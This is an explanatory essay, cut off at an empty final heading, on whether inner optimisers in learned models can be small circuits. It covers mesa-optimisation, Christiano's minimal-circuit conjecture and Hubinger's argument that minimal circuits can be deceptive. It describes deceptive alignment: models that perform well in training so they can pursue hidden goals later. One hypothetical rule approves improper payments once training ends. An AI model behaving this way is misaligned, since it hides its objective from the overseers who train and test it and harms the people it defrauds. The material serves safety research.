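# Can an inner optimiser be a small circuit inside a learned model?

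## Inner optimisers, circuits and the claims to be judged

An inner optimiser is a learned algorithm, or a part of one, that searches over options and ranks them by an objective it represents. In machine learning, developers write a learning algorithm and a way of scoring results, and the learning algorithm produces the final program. Some AI safety researchers worry that this program may itself be a search process with an objective that nobody chose. There is also a hope that such a process would be a small circuit, a compact piece of computation that developers could remove, detect, or use to limit what the whole system does.

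*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied most of the vocabulary for inner optimisers. A neural network is an arrangement of arithmetic operations with many adjustable values, called weights, and each setting of the weights is a different model. Training searches over these settings, usually by gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each improve the score on the training examples. The resulting model may be a collection of rules of thumb, or it may be a program that, each time it runs, considers candidate plans or answers and picks one by a criterion stored inside it. The paper calls the second kind of model a "mesa-optimizer" and its criterion the "mesa-objective". Older writing calls such a model a "daemon".

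Their definition concerns the algorithm inside a system, not its outward effects. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search. They also apply the term to the network as a whole and warn against picturing a separate agent inside it. Asking about small circuits requires the wider term "inner optimiser", which also covers part of a network, because an optimiser defined as the whole model cannot be a small part of it.

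### Search and fixed rules

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model trained to output a path through one particular maze. One model could succeed by storing the route as a list of turns. Another could take the map as input, try passages, back out of dead ends and output a route that reaches the exit. Both give the same answer on the training maze. If a wall is moved to block that route, the first model still outputs it, while the second finds a new one. Only the second is an inner optimiser, because it searches through possible routes for one that meets its objective of reaching the exit.

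The two models also differ in length and in how much work they do when they run. If every junction offers two ways on, a stored route takes one bit per junction, so it takes 60 bits for a small maze with 60 junctions and 5,000 bits for a large one with 5,000. Suppose the path-finder takes 1,000 bits to write down. It is then longer than the stored route for the small maze, but much shorter for the large one. When the programs run, the stored route needs only one look-up at each junction, while the path-finder may explore most of the maze before it gets out.

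Searching models with different objectives can perform equally well in training, so good performance does not show which objective a model has. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger describes small training mazes with a green arrow at the exit. A model that searches for the exit and a model that searches for the arrow act alike in these mazes. They behave differently only in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The model that searches for the arrow is a mild example of deceptive behaviour, which means performing well in training while being disposed to pursue a different objective under other conditions.

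Deceptive alignment is a narrower and more worrying case, in which the model performs well in training because doing so serves its own objective later. Hubinger and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards reaching corner A, while the model's objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the model only after each of the first two. If the model goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its objective with A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three. Behaving well until training ends therefore serves the model's objective best, if the model can take the schedule into account. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) treats the broader notion as the one that matters for safety, provided the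 failure outside training is malign.

### Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Each gate takes bits as input and outputs one bit. AND outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, OR outputs 1 when at least one is, and NOT flips its input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. For example, a circuit of size four and depth three can test whether exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. It computes "a OR b" and "NOT (a AND b)", then combines the results with a final AND.

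Seven copies of this block can determine whether eight bits contain an odd number of 1s. Chaining the copies one after another gives a circuit of 28 gates and depth 21. Arranging them like the rounds of a knockout tournament still takes 28 gates but reduces the depth to 9. Size, the number of gates, measures the total work, and depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

A circuit has no loops, so each gate acts once per input. A short program that repeats one step a million times becomes a circuit with roughly a million copies of that step. Circuit size therefore measures how much computation a program performs, regardless of how briefly the program can be described. The minimal circuit for a task is the one with the fewest gates that solves the task to a given standard.

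A network that takes a fixed number of steps is a circuit in this sense. Its weights and internal values have finite precision, so they are strings of bits that logic gates can add and multiply. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes how theorists translate transformers, the type of network behind current language models, into circuits. They build a small Boolean circuit for each part of the computation in each layer, then connect these circuits. If the number of layers is fixed and gates can take any number of inputs, the resulting circuit has a fixed depth. More capable kinds of transformer need to average many numbers, so their circuits also need threshold gates, which can count.

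*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer input makes the model's circuit wider but never deeper. Depth grows only when the model writes a token (a word or a piece of one) and takes it back in as input, so writing T tokens takes T passes in sequence. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer of constant depth can simulate any Boolean circuit of size T by writing T intermediate steps. A model that writes out its reasoning can therefore run a search with far more dependent steps than it could in a single pass.

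An inner optimiser in a network is then always a circuit, because the entire network is one. Only the word "small" gives the claim content. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks also use the term "sub-circuit" for a subset of the network's components and connections that they run after removing or freezing the rest.

### Simplicity bias and speed bias

Many models usually fit the same training data, and the biases of the learning process determine which one emerges. A simplicity bias favours algorithms with short descriptions, however long they run, while a speed bias favours algorithms that use little computation. In the large maze, a simplicity bias favours the path-finder and a speed bias favours the stored route. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that, in general, simplicity bias favours inner optimisers and speed bias disfavours them. In the talk *How likely is deceptive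 alignment?*, Hubinger adds that speed in ordinary practice works more as a hard cap than as a preference, because a model's size limits how long it can run. The minimal circuit is the extreme case of speed bias, except that gate count includes work done in parallel, which does not add to running time.

There is decent evidence that real networks lean towards simplicity. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises work in which common network designs, even with random weights, produce simple, compressible functions much more often than complex ones. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that the standard practice of keeping weights small acts as a strong preference for short programs. It is less clear what this bias explains. The survey *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds no proof connecting an individual model's simplicity to its success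 on new data, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) expresses doubt that the bias seen in experiments on Boolean functions can stand in for the theoretical universal preference for short programs. Evidence about which function a network computes also doesn't establish how the network computes it, since many functions can be computed either with or without search.

### Two nestings

"Small" can refer to two comparisons. One is between the useful work inside the optimiser and the optimiser's whole computation. Jessica Taylor, in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, imagines an agent that wants a rocket to reach Neptune. It could think about rockets directly, or it could simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens might supply a working rocket, because that suits them too, and fill it with robots that pursue the aliens' own goals. The rocket engineering in that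 simulation may be a small or large share of the computation, and it may or may not still work once the rest is removed.

The other comparison is between the optimiser and the model that contains it. A model that plans may also parse sentences, recognise objects and recall facts, and its search could use a small part of the network or all of it. The answer depends partly on what counts as the optimiser. In his talk, Hubinger describes a model as a world model, an optimisation procedure and an objective. The procedure alone might be compact, but it might take up most of the network if we include the knowledge it uses to predict consequences.

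The useful part of an optimiser can be small compared with the optimiser even when the optimiser is not small compared with the model, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model is equivalent to a million gates, the optimiser accounts for 990,000 of them, and 10,000 of the optimiser's gates do the useful work. The useful gates are about 1% of the optimiser, but deleting the optimiser would remove 99% of the model. Now suppose the optimiser has 10,000 gates, of which 9,900 do useful work. The optimiser is only 1% of the model, but removing its gates that do not serve the task saves just 100 gates.

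The minimal circuit for the task is separate from both comparisons. It need not exist inside the optimiser or the model, and it may be a circuit that no training run has ever produced.

### Five claims

The proposal that an inner optimiser is a small circuit, and that its smallness helps with safety, contains five separate claims.

1. *Someone could cut the useful work out of the optimiser.* On this claim, any inner optimiser that solves a task contains a smaller circuit that solves it equally well without the optimiser's own objective. Developers would then never have to accept an unwanted objective as the price of a capability. A bare proof of existence would tell them only that a safer replacement is there. A practical method of extraction would give it to them.

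2. *The minimal circuit for a task contains no inner optimiser.* This is a conjecture from Paul Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, and Hubinger and colleagues put forward a version that also covers circuits of minimal depth. A weaker version allows the minimal circuit to search and denies only that it behaves deceptively. If the weaker version held, a strong enough preference for little computation might prevent deception during training, and *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* presents such a preference as a technique for that purpose. Christiano saw little intrinsic importance in the question, since almost all realistic learning procedures have a strong simplicity bias, and hoped mainly that answering it would yield useful concepts.

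3. *Trained networks hold their search in a small part.* This is an empirical claim about the models that training actually produces, which are not minimal circuits. If it is true, an overseer could monitor or disable the search and leave the model's other abilities largely in place. Checking the search would also take much less work than checking the whole network.

4. *Researchers can find that part.* A compact search process could sit among billions of weights without anyone recognising it. Hubinger and colleagues describe what a working method of recognition would provide: it would show whether a system optimises, what it optimises for and what information it uses, and it would help developers to train against dangerous cases. John Wentworth, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, has a more ambitious use for it. If a model contains both a general-purpose search process and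 an internal concept of what its users intend, developers could locate the two and point the search at the concept.

5. *Finding it bounds the model's behaviour.* A bound is a statement about what the model will or will not do across a whole range of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tried. It would offer an assurance that testing cannot, because a deceptive model can pass every test it meets in training. A bound also requires more than a location, since it has to cover whatever the rest of the network can do to the output. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues saw a further obstacle to checking a network for dangerous optimisation, which was that nobody had a formal specification of optimisation to check against.

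## Whether the useful work can be cut out of the optimiser

An optimiser that solves a task must contain whatever computation produces the solution. Jessica Taylor's rocket example is an early attempt to work out when that computation can be separated from the optimiser's own objective. Paul Christiano drew on it for his conjecture about minimal circuits.

### Taylor's rocket model

Taylor wrote the example while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, in a post that LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates to 11 February 2017. It starts from a puzzle about knowledge. Agent A simulates an alien agent, B, and expects a better rocket from B than from its own thinking about rockets. This is odd because A runs the simulation and so carries out every step of B's thinking, yet it expects thinking about B's thinking about rockets to work better than thinking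 about rockets directly.

In the formal version, a rocket design is a string of bits, z. S(z) is 1 if the rocket reaches Neptune and 0 if it doesn't. T(z) is 1 if the rocket is treacherous, meaning that it also serves B's values at A's expense, and 0 if it isn't. A wants a successful rocket more than it wants to avoid a treacherous one, so its utility can be S(z) − ½T(z). Any weight between zero and one in place of the half would give the same result. B wants a treacherous rocket, so its utility can be T(z).

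Taylor uses a hash function to make a successful design hard to find but easy to check. A hash function scrambles any string into an output that looks random, and the only practical way to get a particular kind of output is to try one string after another. The rocket design z succeeds if its hash starts with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if the first bit of z is 1. A random string succeeds with probability 1 in 2^100, so blind search takes about 10^30 attempts, or about 40 billion years at a trillion attempts per second. Checking a design takes one evaluation of the hash.

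The model then runs as follows.

1. B knows two successful designs. One starts with 0 and is clean, and the other starts with 1 and is treacherous. A knows neither.
2. B sends A the treacherous design.
3. A computes its hash, finds the 100 zeros and knows that the rocket will work. A also sees that the first bit is 1.
4. If A accepts, its utility is 1 − ½ = ½. If A refuses, it has to guess a design of its own, which will almost certainly fail and give it 0. A accepts.

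A sees the treacherous bit and takes the design anyway, because it has nothing better. A cannot repair the design by changing the first bit to 0, because the altered string has an entirely different hash. Taylor also assumes that both agents use causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it causes. A chooses after the message has arrived, so it treats B's choice of message as fixed. If A could credibly commit to refusing treacherous rockets, and B had some use for a working rocket of any kind, B might send the clean design.

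If A can also see the two designs that B knows, it picks the clean one, gets a utility of 1 and ignores B's message, so B can't manipulate it. The whole problem came from assuming that B knows something A doesn't. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Taylor finds this assumption strange for an idealised agent. A has also computed every logical fact that B works out, such as the hash of a certain string, because A simulates B. In principle, A should be able to use these facts directly.

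Existing theoretical designs don't separate the useful work from the optimiser that does it. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which small programs, called traders, bet on them. A trader can work out a fact before the market's prices reflect it, and the inductor learns the fact only through the trader's bets. Taylor suggests that a better algorithm might update on every fact computed anywhere inside it. This would be impossible if simulating agents with other values were the most efficient way to work out some facts, and asking those agents were the only way to use their thoughts.

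### The price of reading the second agent's knowledge

Even if the facts are all somewhere in A's memory, A may not be able to recognise them. Commenters on Taylor's post point out that a bounded agent might need about 2^n steps to solve a problem that an opaque algorithm approximately solves in n² steps. For n = 100, that is about 10^30 steps against 10,000. Extracting the information in the opaque algorithm might also take unreasonably long, and one commenter suspects that extracting it will conflict with running efficiently.

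Christiano later tried to state exactly what A would have to achieve. *Towards formalizing universality* considers a question-answering system that is allowed only slightly more computation than some other computation, C, and asks whether the system is better informed than C. The comparison is from the viewpoint of a judge with expectations E. Let E₁ be the system's beliefs and E₂ any beliefs that an interpreter could reasonably attribute to C. Then E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

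E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

The judge always sides with the system over C. If the system gives a rocket a 70% chance of success and C's beliefs imply 20%, the judge who learns both numbers also puts the chance at 70%. As far as the judge can tell, a system that dominates every such C has all the information C has. If C forms a plan to trick the system, the judge does not expect the plan to work. This doesn't guarantee that the plan will fail, but Christiano thinks it would be enough to remove the reason for worrying.

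One of the post's examples shows how hard this is. Suppose C predicts events in a room by simulating it atom by atom, and the room contains two people. C contains detailed information about what they think, but only as positions of atoms. The system has to find hypotheses that translate between atoms and thoughts, and test them against what it already knows about people. A's simulation of an alien civilisation presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Christiano doubts that any of the practical systems the post proposes would meet the standard without additional mechanisms.

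Taylor had partly retracted the original argument by then, accepting in a second post, which the LessWrong Wiki dates to 23 February 2017, that it probably holds in some cases but not in general. Maximally efficient agents may well contain subagents with other goals and use some of their resources to guard against them, much as an animal has an immune system. The post models an agent as a hierarchy in which each level passes subgoals to the level below, and a goal can become corrupted each time it is passed down.

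Guarding each handover could take a lot of resources. Taylor imagines a world that devotes 10% more resources to security against nations, while every nation devotes 10% more to security against cities, and so on down to the parts of cells. If each level multiplies the resources needed by 1.1, ten levels multiply them by about 2.6. Taylor was unsure how realistic this is. One reply objected that many powerful optimisers don't seem to have this problem, and gave the example of the human visual system, which never appears to attempt a takeover. Another accepted that the overhead might grow with the logarithm of the system's complexity, which would rule out any proof of perfect efficiency, but said it was unlikely to be large enough to matter in practice.

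### Christiano's conjecture

The minimal circuit offers a way to avoid the difficulty of extracting the useful work. In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting his own behaviour to some level of accuracy, can be an optimiser with its own agenda, and he suspected that it cannot. He was fairly convinced that such optimisers are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs and ignores how long they run. His intuition was that the problem comes from this unlimited computation, whereas a minimal circuit has no computation to spare.

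In one of Christiano's two versions of the intuition, the optimiser predicts well only because doing so helps it get something else. It therefore has to work out whether to predict well, and in training the answer is always yes. A circuit with that answer built in would make the same predictions with fewer gates, and the answer could never change.

The other version is closer to Taylor's example. The optimiser does some real work to solve the problem, so it must already contain a smaller circuit that does this work. Taylor's agent has to find a way to read out B's knowledge, but the minimal circuit is by definition at least as small as any other circuit that solves the problem, including any that reads out this knowledge with little computation. Christiano therefore regards his question as an easy version of Taylor's.

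### Counting gates

The intuition assumes a circuit like the following, whose gate counts are invented. The circuit outputs an eight-bit answer. It has 600 task gates that work out the right answer, 300 gates that decide whether to cooperate, and 100 that work out a different answer for when it doesn't. A selector chooses between the two answers, using two AND gates and an OR gate for each bit and one NOT gate overall, which makes 25. The total is 1,025 gates. If the circuit decides to cooperate on every input that counts towards the score, a developer can delete everything except the 600 task gates without changing the score, so the original circuit was not minimal.

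Sharing gates reduces the saving but does not remove it. Suppose 250 of the 300 decision gates do general reasoning that the task also uses, so they are already counted among the 600. The circuit then has 600 + 50 + 100 + 25 = 775 gates, and deleting the parts that serve only the motive still saves 175.

In any circuit, if a gate outputs the same bit on every scored input, replacing it with a constant leaves the score unchanged and makes the circuit smaller. A minimal circuit therefore has no gate that only checks for a chance to misbehave and outputs "no" on every scored input.

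The saving disappears when the optimiser makes no separate decision to cooperate. Suppose a circuit of 700 gates generates candidate answers and ranks them by its own objective, which takes 80 of the gates to compute. On every scored input, the answer that ranks highest happens to be the right one. If ranking by the task's real criterion would take 120 gates, a circuit that used that criterion would have 740 gates, so the circuit with the wrong objective is smaller. Deleting its 80 gates would leave the search with no way to rank candidates. Christiano's intuition assumes that the unwanted objective is an addition to the machinery that solves the task, but here it is a smaller substitute for part of that machinery.

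An unwanted preference can even require no extra gates. A commenter on Christiano's post considers a program that plans a salesman's tour of several cities by trying the possible routes in turn. If the program has a preference for visiting a particular city first, it can try the routes that start there before the others. It will then choose one of those routes whenever one would satisfy the user. An optimiser can also act on its own preferences wherever the required standard is below the best that the circuit could achieve. Another commenter imagines that systems without such an optimiser reach 97% accuracy, while one with an optimiser could reach 99%. The optimiser could deliver 98%, beat its rivals and use the remaining 1% of cases for its own ends. Competition from similar systems would reduce that margin, but it would not affect choices between answers that score equally well.

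### Upstream and downstream optimisers

Human evolution is the best-known case of one objective standing in for another. The LessWrong Wiki uses it to explain the word "daemon". Natural selection optimises for reproductive fitness, and it produced humans, who pursue goals that no longer track fitness reliably. Wei Dai, who had raised a similar idea on the SL4 mailing list in 2003, used the case to object to Christiano's conjecture. Dai's example is the smallest circuit that does as well as a human at spreading its genes in some range of environments. Working out every action from the goal of maximum fitness would take a great deal of computation, and pursuing tasty food and friends directly would take less. The circuit would keep pursuing them in a new environment, even where they no longer helped it spread its genes.

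Another commenter argued that Taylor's picture of cutting doesn't fit humans. A human who does well by evolution's standard pursues food, company and status, and has children partly as a result. No part of that human maximises fitness while a separate part waits for a chance to work against it. The commenter also guessed that goals account for roughly none of the size of a human mind, so swapping one set for another would hardly change the gate count.

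Christiano accepted the objection and responded with a distinction. Let X be what training rewards.

- An *upstream* daemon pursues something that leads to X in training. A taste for ripe fruit is upstream of reproduction, because eating well keeps an animal alive to reproduce.
- A *downstream* daemon pursues something that X leads to. A predictor that wants to survive, and knows that training discards bad predictors, predicts well in order to survive.

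Only a downstream daemon reasons from its goal back to X, so only a downstream daemon can be replaced by a smaller circuit that skips the reasoning and goes straight to "yes". Christiano concluded that his arguments plausibly apply only to downstream daemons. Upstream daemons correspond to the 700-gate circuit above, which is small because of its substitute objective.

This is a large concession, because Christiano also considered upstream daemons much more likely. However, he thought they were easier to deal with, because developers can test a model in a broader range of situations and look for places where its objective differs from theirs. An upstream daemon has no reason to hide the difference, whereas a downstream daemon is an adversary that looks for the first opportunity to defect unnoticed, and testing makes it more cautious.

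Christiano describes a common worry in which an upstream optimiser becomes downstream as it grows more capable. At first it pursues some goal Y because doing so produced X in training. Later it understands that its developers want X, and produces X deliberately to protect its pursuit of Y. This is deceptive alignment. A minimal circuit would leave out the reasoning about what the developers want if the simpler pursuit of Y already scored well enough on every input. If that reasoning earned a better score, the circuit might have to keep some of it.

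### Tasks that contain an agent

Some tasks cannot be solved without simulating an agent, so the broad form of the conjecture is false for them. One commenter on *Open question* describes a circuit that takes any computer program up to some length and outputs every stage of its run, up to some number of steps. Even the smallest circuit for this task simulates a person with goals when its input is a program that emulates a human brain. The person comes from the input program rather than from the search for a small circuit.

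In another proposed counterexample, a developer trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows that the later games will differ, so during training it acts like a weaker character, chosen so that the best strategy against that character leaves the developer open to a devastating reply. The developer learns that strategy, wins in training and then loses the later games. The predictor contains a scheming agent because it predicts one accurately. Christiano's side of the discussion accepted that the conjecture would have to be limited to "generic" problems, which do not already have an agent built into them, but nobody defined "generic".

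One case in the comments is a circuit that predicts what Christiano would say after thinking about a question for n time steps, where n is at most k. The obvious design chains k copies of a circuit that simulates one step, and adds a selector that takes the output of copy n. Leaving out the selector and always using the last copy makes the circuit smaller. The prediction is still right if the simulated Christiano reaches his answer by step n and then repeats it until step k. He could do this on every question that might come up in training, but use the spare steps to plan something else when he recognises that a question comes from outside training.

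With ten copies of 1,000 gates each and a selector of 200, leaving out the selector saves only about 2%, but a minimal circuit must still omit it. Omitting it creates spare thinking time that the larger circuit did not have. The same thing can happen in a circuit with no agent. Testing whether exactly one of two bits is 1 takes four gates, but if the two bits are never both 1 in training, a single OR gate gives the same answers there and is wrong only when both bits are 1. Minimising a circuit for the scored inputs removes the gates that would have kept it correct on other inputs.

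It may be possible to shrink the predictor further. Someone asked in reply why a single one-step simulator would not be enough, since the simulated Christiano repeats himself anyway. It would not be enough if some training questions require more than one step of thought. The commenter who proposed the predictor had also considered removing whatever part of the simulated Christiano recognises that a question comes from outside training. This is more promising, because a minimal circuit cannot contain a gate that always outputs "training" on scored inputs. The commenter answered that a neural network might spread the recognition across parts that also contribute to ordinary answers, where its effect would look like noise. The counterexample works only if no smaller circuit can reproduce the ordinary answers without that noise, and nobody has shown this.

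Christiano called the lack of clear concepts the "first and most serious difficulty". One proposed definition was that a circuit contains a daemon if it displays more optimisation than its task requires. A commenter showed that this definition would also cover harmless circuits. In the commenter's example, a circuit must guess, with high probability, the output of a powerful agent whose output is replaced by something random 5% of the time. The smallest such circuit would not memorise the random outputs, because that would take extra gates. It would act as the agent would have acted without the noise, and so pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the noisy agent does. Christiano expected better definitions to emerge from attempts at a proof. He later found Hubinger's argument, in which a minimal circuit does some learning of its own, a reasonably convincing negative answer to his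 question.

### Existence and construction

Where the intuition does hold, the natural way to prove it would be to describe a method that takes any circuit containing an optimiser, finds the part that does the useful work, and outputs that part as a smaller circuit. Christiano points out that no efficient method can do this for every circuit, because programs can be obfuscated, which means rewritten so that they compute the same function but nobody can feasibly tell from the code how they work.

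Suppose somebody obfuscates the 1,025-gate circuit, which has separate task and motive parts. The new circuit gives the same outputs but no longer has a visible block of 300 gates that computes the decision to cooperate. An efficient method that always found a smaller, clean circuit would have to recover the task computation from the obfuscated one. Strong enough obfuscation would prevent this, so if it is possible, no such method exists.

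The smaller circuit still exists in this example, since the 600 task gates solved the problem before anyone scrambled them. One commenter asked whether every obfuscated circuit has a readable counterpart that is at least as small, in which case a proof could work with the readable one. A circuit that somebody wrote clearly and then scrambled has such a counterpart, but a circuit produced by training may never have had a readable version.

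Another commenter observed that Christiano's question is only about existence, so a method for finding the smaller circuit could take any amount of time. Such a method always exists, because there are finitely many smaller circuits for a fixed number of input bits, and somebody with unlimited time could list them all and test each one on every input. Rice's theorem, a result about undecidable questions that one commenter cited as an obstacle, does not apply, because it concerns programs that may run forever and a circuit always stops. But the list is far too long to test in practice. With 20 input bits and 100 gates, each an AND, an OR or a NOT, there are about 10^359 ways to build a circuit gate by gate.

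A proof of the conjecture would therefore have to show that a smaller circuit for the same task exists, without giving an efficient way to construct it. Mathematicians often prove existence this way, for instance by counting or by contradiction. Such a proof would be of limited use to a developer who wants to remove the objective from a trained model, because the developer would still have no feasible way to get from the model to the smaller circuit.

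## Whether the smallest circuit for a task can itself be deceptive

Christiano's conjecture is a claim about every task in its scope, so a single counterexample would refute it. Evan Hubinger looked for one in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, which came from research at OpenAI under Christiano's mentorship. He addresses the weaker version, which denies only that the minimal circuit is deceptive. He concludes that if two assumptions hold, some task has a deceptive minimal circuit.

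Hubinger grants that a minimal circuit that acts directly has no spare gates for checking whether it is still in training. His argument concerns circuits that first learn what to do and then do it, because the fastest way to find a program does not usually find the fastest program. Similarly, a cook who has to serve dinner as soon as possible will take the first adequate recipe, which may be a slow one, rather than spend an hour looking for the quickest.

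### The argument

Hubinger describes each task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step action in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. It has five parts:

- X, the set of possible states;
- A, the set of possible actions;
- p, the probability of starting in each state;
- P, the probability of moving to each next state, given the present state and the action;
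- r, the reward for taking an action in a state.

In a maze, a state could be a map with a position marked on it, and an action could be a step in some direction. P would move the position unless a wall is in the way, and r would be 1 for stepping through the exit and 0 otherwise.

A policy π chooses an action in each state. Let V(π, T) be the average total reward that π earns on task T, and let V(π, T | x) be the average for runs that start in state x. Let C(π, x) be true if π behaves deceptively in state x. A policy counts as deceptive on a task if C(π, x) is true for at least one of the task's states, even if that state never comes up when the policy is scored.

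The argument needs two assumptions.

1. For some set of n tasks, the minimal circuit first learns a policy and then runs it. Call this circuit L. It is the smallest circuit whose average reward over the n tasks is at least some threshold B.
2. On one of these tasks, T_bad, the policy that L learns and runs is deceptive.

Hubinger illustrates the first assumption with tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data". People solve such tasks with machine learning, so it seems plausible that the smallest circuit would too. For the second assumption, Hubinger argues that many short programs are powerful optimisers with simple objectives, and that very few simple objectives are ones developers want. Many of these optimisers would perform well in training because being selected serves their objectives. A learning process that favours short programs is therefore likely to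 find one of them. Hubinger expects fast learning processes to favour short programs to some degree if most real data follow simple patterns.

The next step is to combine the n tasks into a single task, U.

1. The states of U are all the states of all n tasks, kept distinct so that each belongs to exactly one task.
2. The actions available in a state are those of the task it belongs to.
3. Each task has the same chance of coming up, so a state x of task T is the starting state with probability p(x)/n, where p is T's own starting distribution.
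4. Rewards and movements within a task stay the same, and the probability of moving from one task to another is zero.
5. The threshold is still B.

A run of U is then just a run of one of the original tasks, chosen at random. Summing over starting states gives

V(π, U) = (1/n) Σ_T Σ_x p(x) V(π, T | x) = (1/n) Σ_T V(π, T).

The reward on U equals the average reward over the n tasks, so a circuit reaches B on U exactly when it reaches B on average over the tasks. L is the smallest circuit that reaches B on average, so it is also the minimal circuit for U. By the second assumption, L behaves deceptively in some state of T_bad. That state is also a state of U, so the minimal circuit for U is deceptive.

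### An instance with three tasks

Suppose the three tasks are sorting coins, sorting leaves and approving payments. Each state contains some labelled examples and one new item, and the action is a label for the new item. A correct label earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The rule behind the labels varies from state to state (for instance, each shop has its own policy on payments), so the circuit has to infer the rule from the examples.

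Suppose also that the minimal circuit, L, has a list of candidate rules with the shortest first. It runs each rule on the examples, picks the first that labels them all correctly, and runs that rule on the new item. Some of the rules for coins need 50 steps, so L has enough gates to run any rule for 50 steps. At 20 gates per step, each run takes 1,000 gates. L scores 0.95 on coins, 0.90 on leaves and 0.97 on payments. Each of the three comes up a third of the time, so L scores 0.94 on the combined task, which is equal to the threshold.

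Two of the candidate rules fit one shop's payment examples. The honest rule compares each payment with the shop's policy. It takes 400 bits to write down and 10 steps to run. The deceptive rule aims to send money to a particular account, and takes 300 bits and 45 steps. It works out that L will discard it if it mislabels an example, so it labels the examples correctly. It approves improper payments to that account only when the new item is dated after the end of training, and no scored state has such a date. L reaches the deceptive rule first because it is shorter, so L runs that rule.

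L has no gates that serve only the deception. It runs the deceptive rule for 45 steps on the same gates that it needs to run 50 steps on coins. Limiting every rule to 40 steps would exclude the deceptive rule and save gates, but it would also lower the score on coins and bring the average below the threshold. L could instead select fast rules over short ones, but it would need extra gates to count steps and compare rules. Those gates would not improve the score, since both rules give the same labels in every scored state, so a minimal circuit leaves them out. The gates that check the date for the deceptive rule have other functions when L runs other rules, so their outputs vary across the scored inputs and constants cannot replace them.

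A deceptive rule might even misbehave in scored states and still pass, because the threshold applies only to the average score. A circuit that scored 1 on both coins and leaves would need only 0.82 on payments to reach an average of 0.94.

### What the proof relies on

One commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive". C could stand for any property of a policy in a state, such as labelling a particular coin as forged, and every step would still hold. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that L learns or searches. It needs only a circuit that is minimal for a set of tasks and has property C on one of them.

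The commenter also pointed out that the converse is trivial, because if a single task has a deceptive minimal circuit, so does the set containing only that task. Hubinger's proof therefore shows that two open problems are equivalent: whether a minimal circuit can be deceptive on a single task, and whether a minimal circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive on one of them. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it. He replied that he included the account of learning to make the assumptions plausible, and that he would be much less confident of similar assumptions about other properties.

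The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the assumptions. The formal part shows that if minimal circuits for varied sets of tasks can be deceptive, then minimal circuits for single tasks can be too. But Hubinger did not give a set of tasks and prove that its minimal circuit learns, and the second assumption already includes the deceptive behaviour described in the conclusion.

The proof is also worded as if there were only one minimal circuit, although there may be several. The review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* points out that two different circuits can solve a task with the same number of gates. The set of minimal circuits is the same for the n tasks as for U, so the argument still works, but with a weaker conclusion. If only some of them are deceptive on T_bad, then U has both a deceptive minimal circuit and an honest one. In the example, a list that puts the honest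 payment rule first might need no more gates. To show that every minimal circuit for U is deceptive, Hubinger would have to assume that every minimal circuit for the original set is deceptive.

The review also limits the conjecture to tasks that do not require deception, a condition missing from Hubinger's formal statement. Without this condition, the result would be uninteresting, because a task could simply reward deception. The payments task meets the condition because the honest rule earns just as much, and a combined task meets it whenever all its parts do.

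### Why the smallest circuit would learn at all

Another commenter, drafting a summary of the post, doubted the first assumption. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a program that does it. That limitation doesn't apply to a minimal circuit, which is the smallest circuit for the task whether or not anybody could find it. If the minimal circuit leaves out deception because it is surplus computation, it should leave out learning too and keep only the policy that learning would have found. If there are several tasks, the circuit could identify the task and then run a stored policy for it.

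Hubinger replied that a circuit is a poor place to store answers, because it needs gates for the whole table, while a fast program can look up one entry and ignore the rest. In a footnote to the post, he accepted that the minimal circuit for a few tasks probably would be a table. But he argued that the table grows with every task, while the circuitry needed to learn each task stays the same size, so with enough tasks the circuit that learns is smaller. He also gave the example of finding the lowest point of any convex (bowl-shaped) function. With enough functions to cover, he would be surprised if anything did much better than a method like gradient descent.

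The commenter first argued that minimal circuits and fastest programs are nearly equivalent, and later withdrew the claim. They accepted that a lookup table would not work for an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected the best circuit to combine very good rules of thumb that solve the problem directly. In their view, people resort to learning when they don't know enough about a problem to write good rules straight away.

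The three-task example does not settle this disagreement. Its rules vary from state to state, so no circuit could store one label for each kind of item. But the correct label is a fixed function of the examples and the new item, and some circuit might compute that function with fewer gates than L and without trying candidate rules. Whether search takes fewer gates than a direct method depends on the task.

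Hubinger thinks learning of this kind could arise outside a constructed example, in any sufficiently diverse environment. He cites work by Ortega and colleagues on "spontaneous meta-learning", in which a system trained on one stream of data acquires a learning procedure that it was not explicitly trained to acquire. A commenter objected that this work does not discuss a trained model that itself runs a search. Hubinger conceded that its proof covers only an equivalence between one source of data and several. He relied on its broader point that a model can learn a learning algorithm without explicit instruction, and he counts a learning algorithm as a kind of search.

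### Where the fault lies

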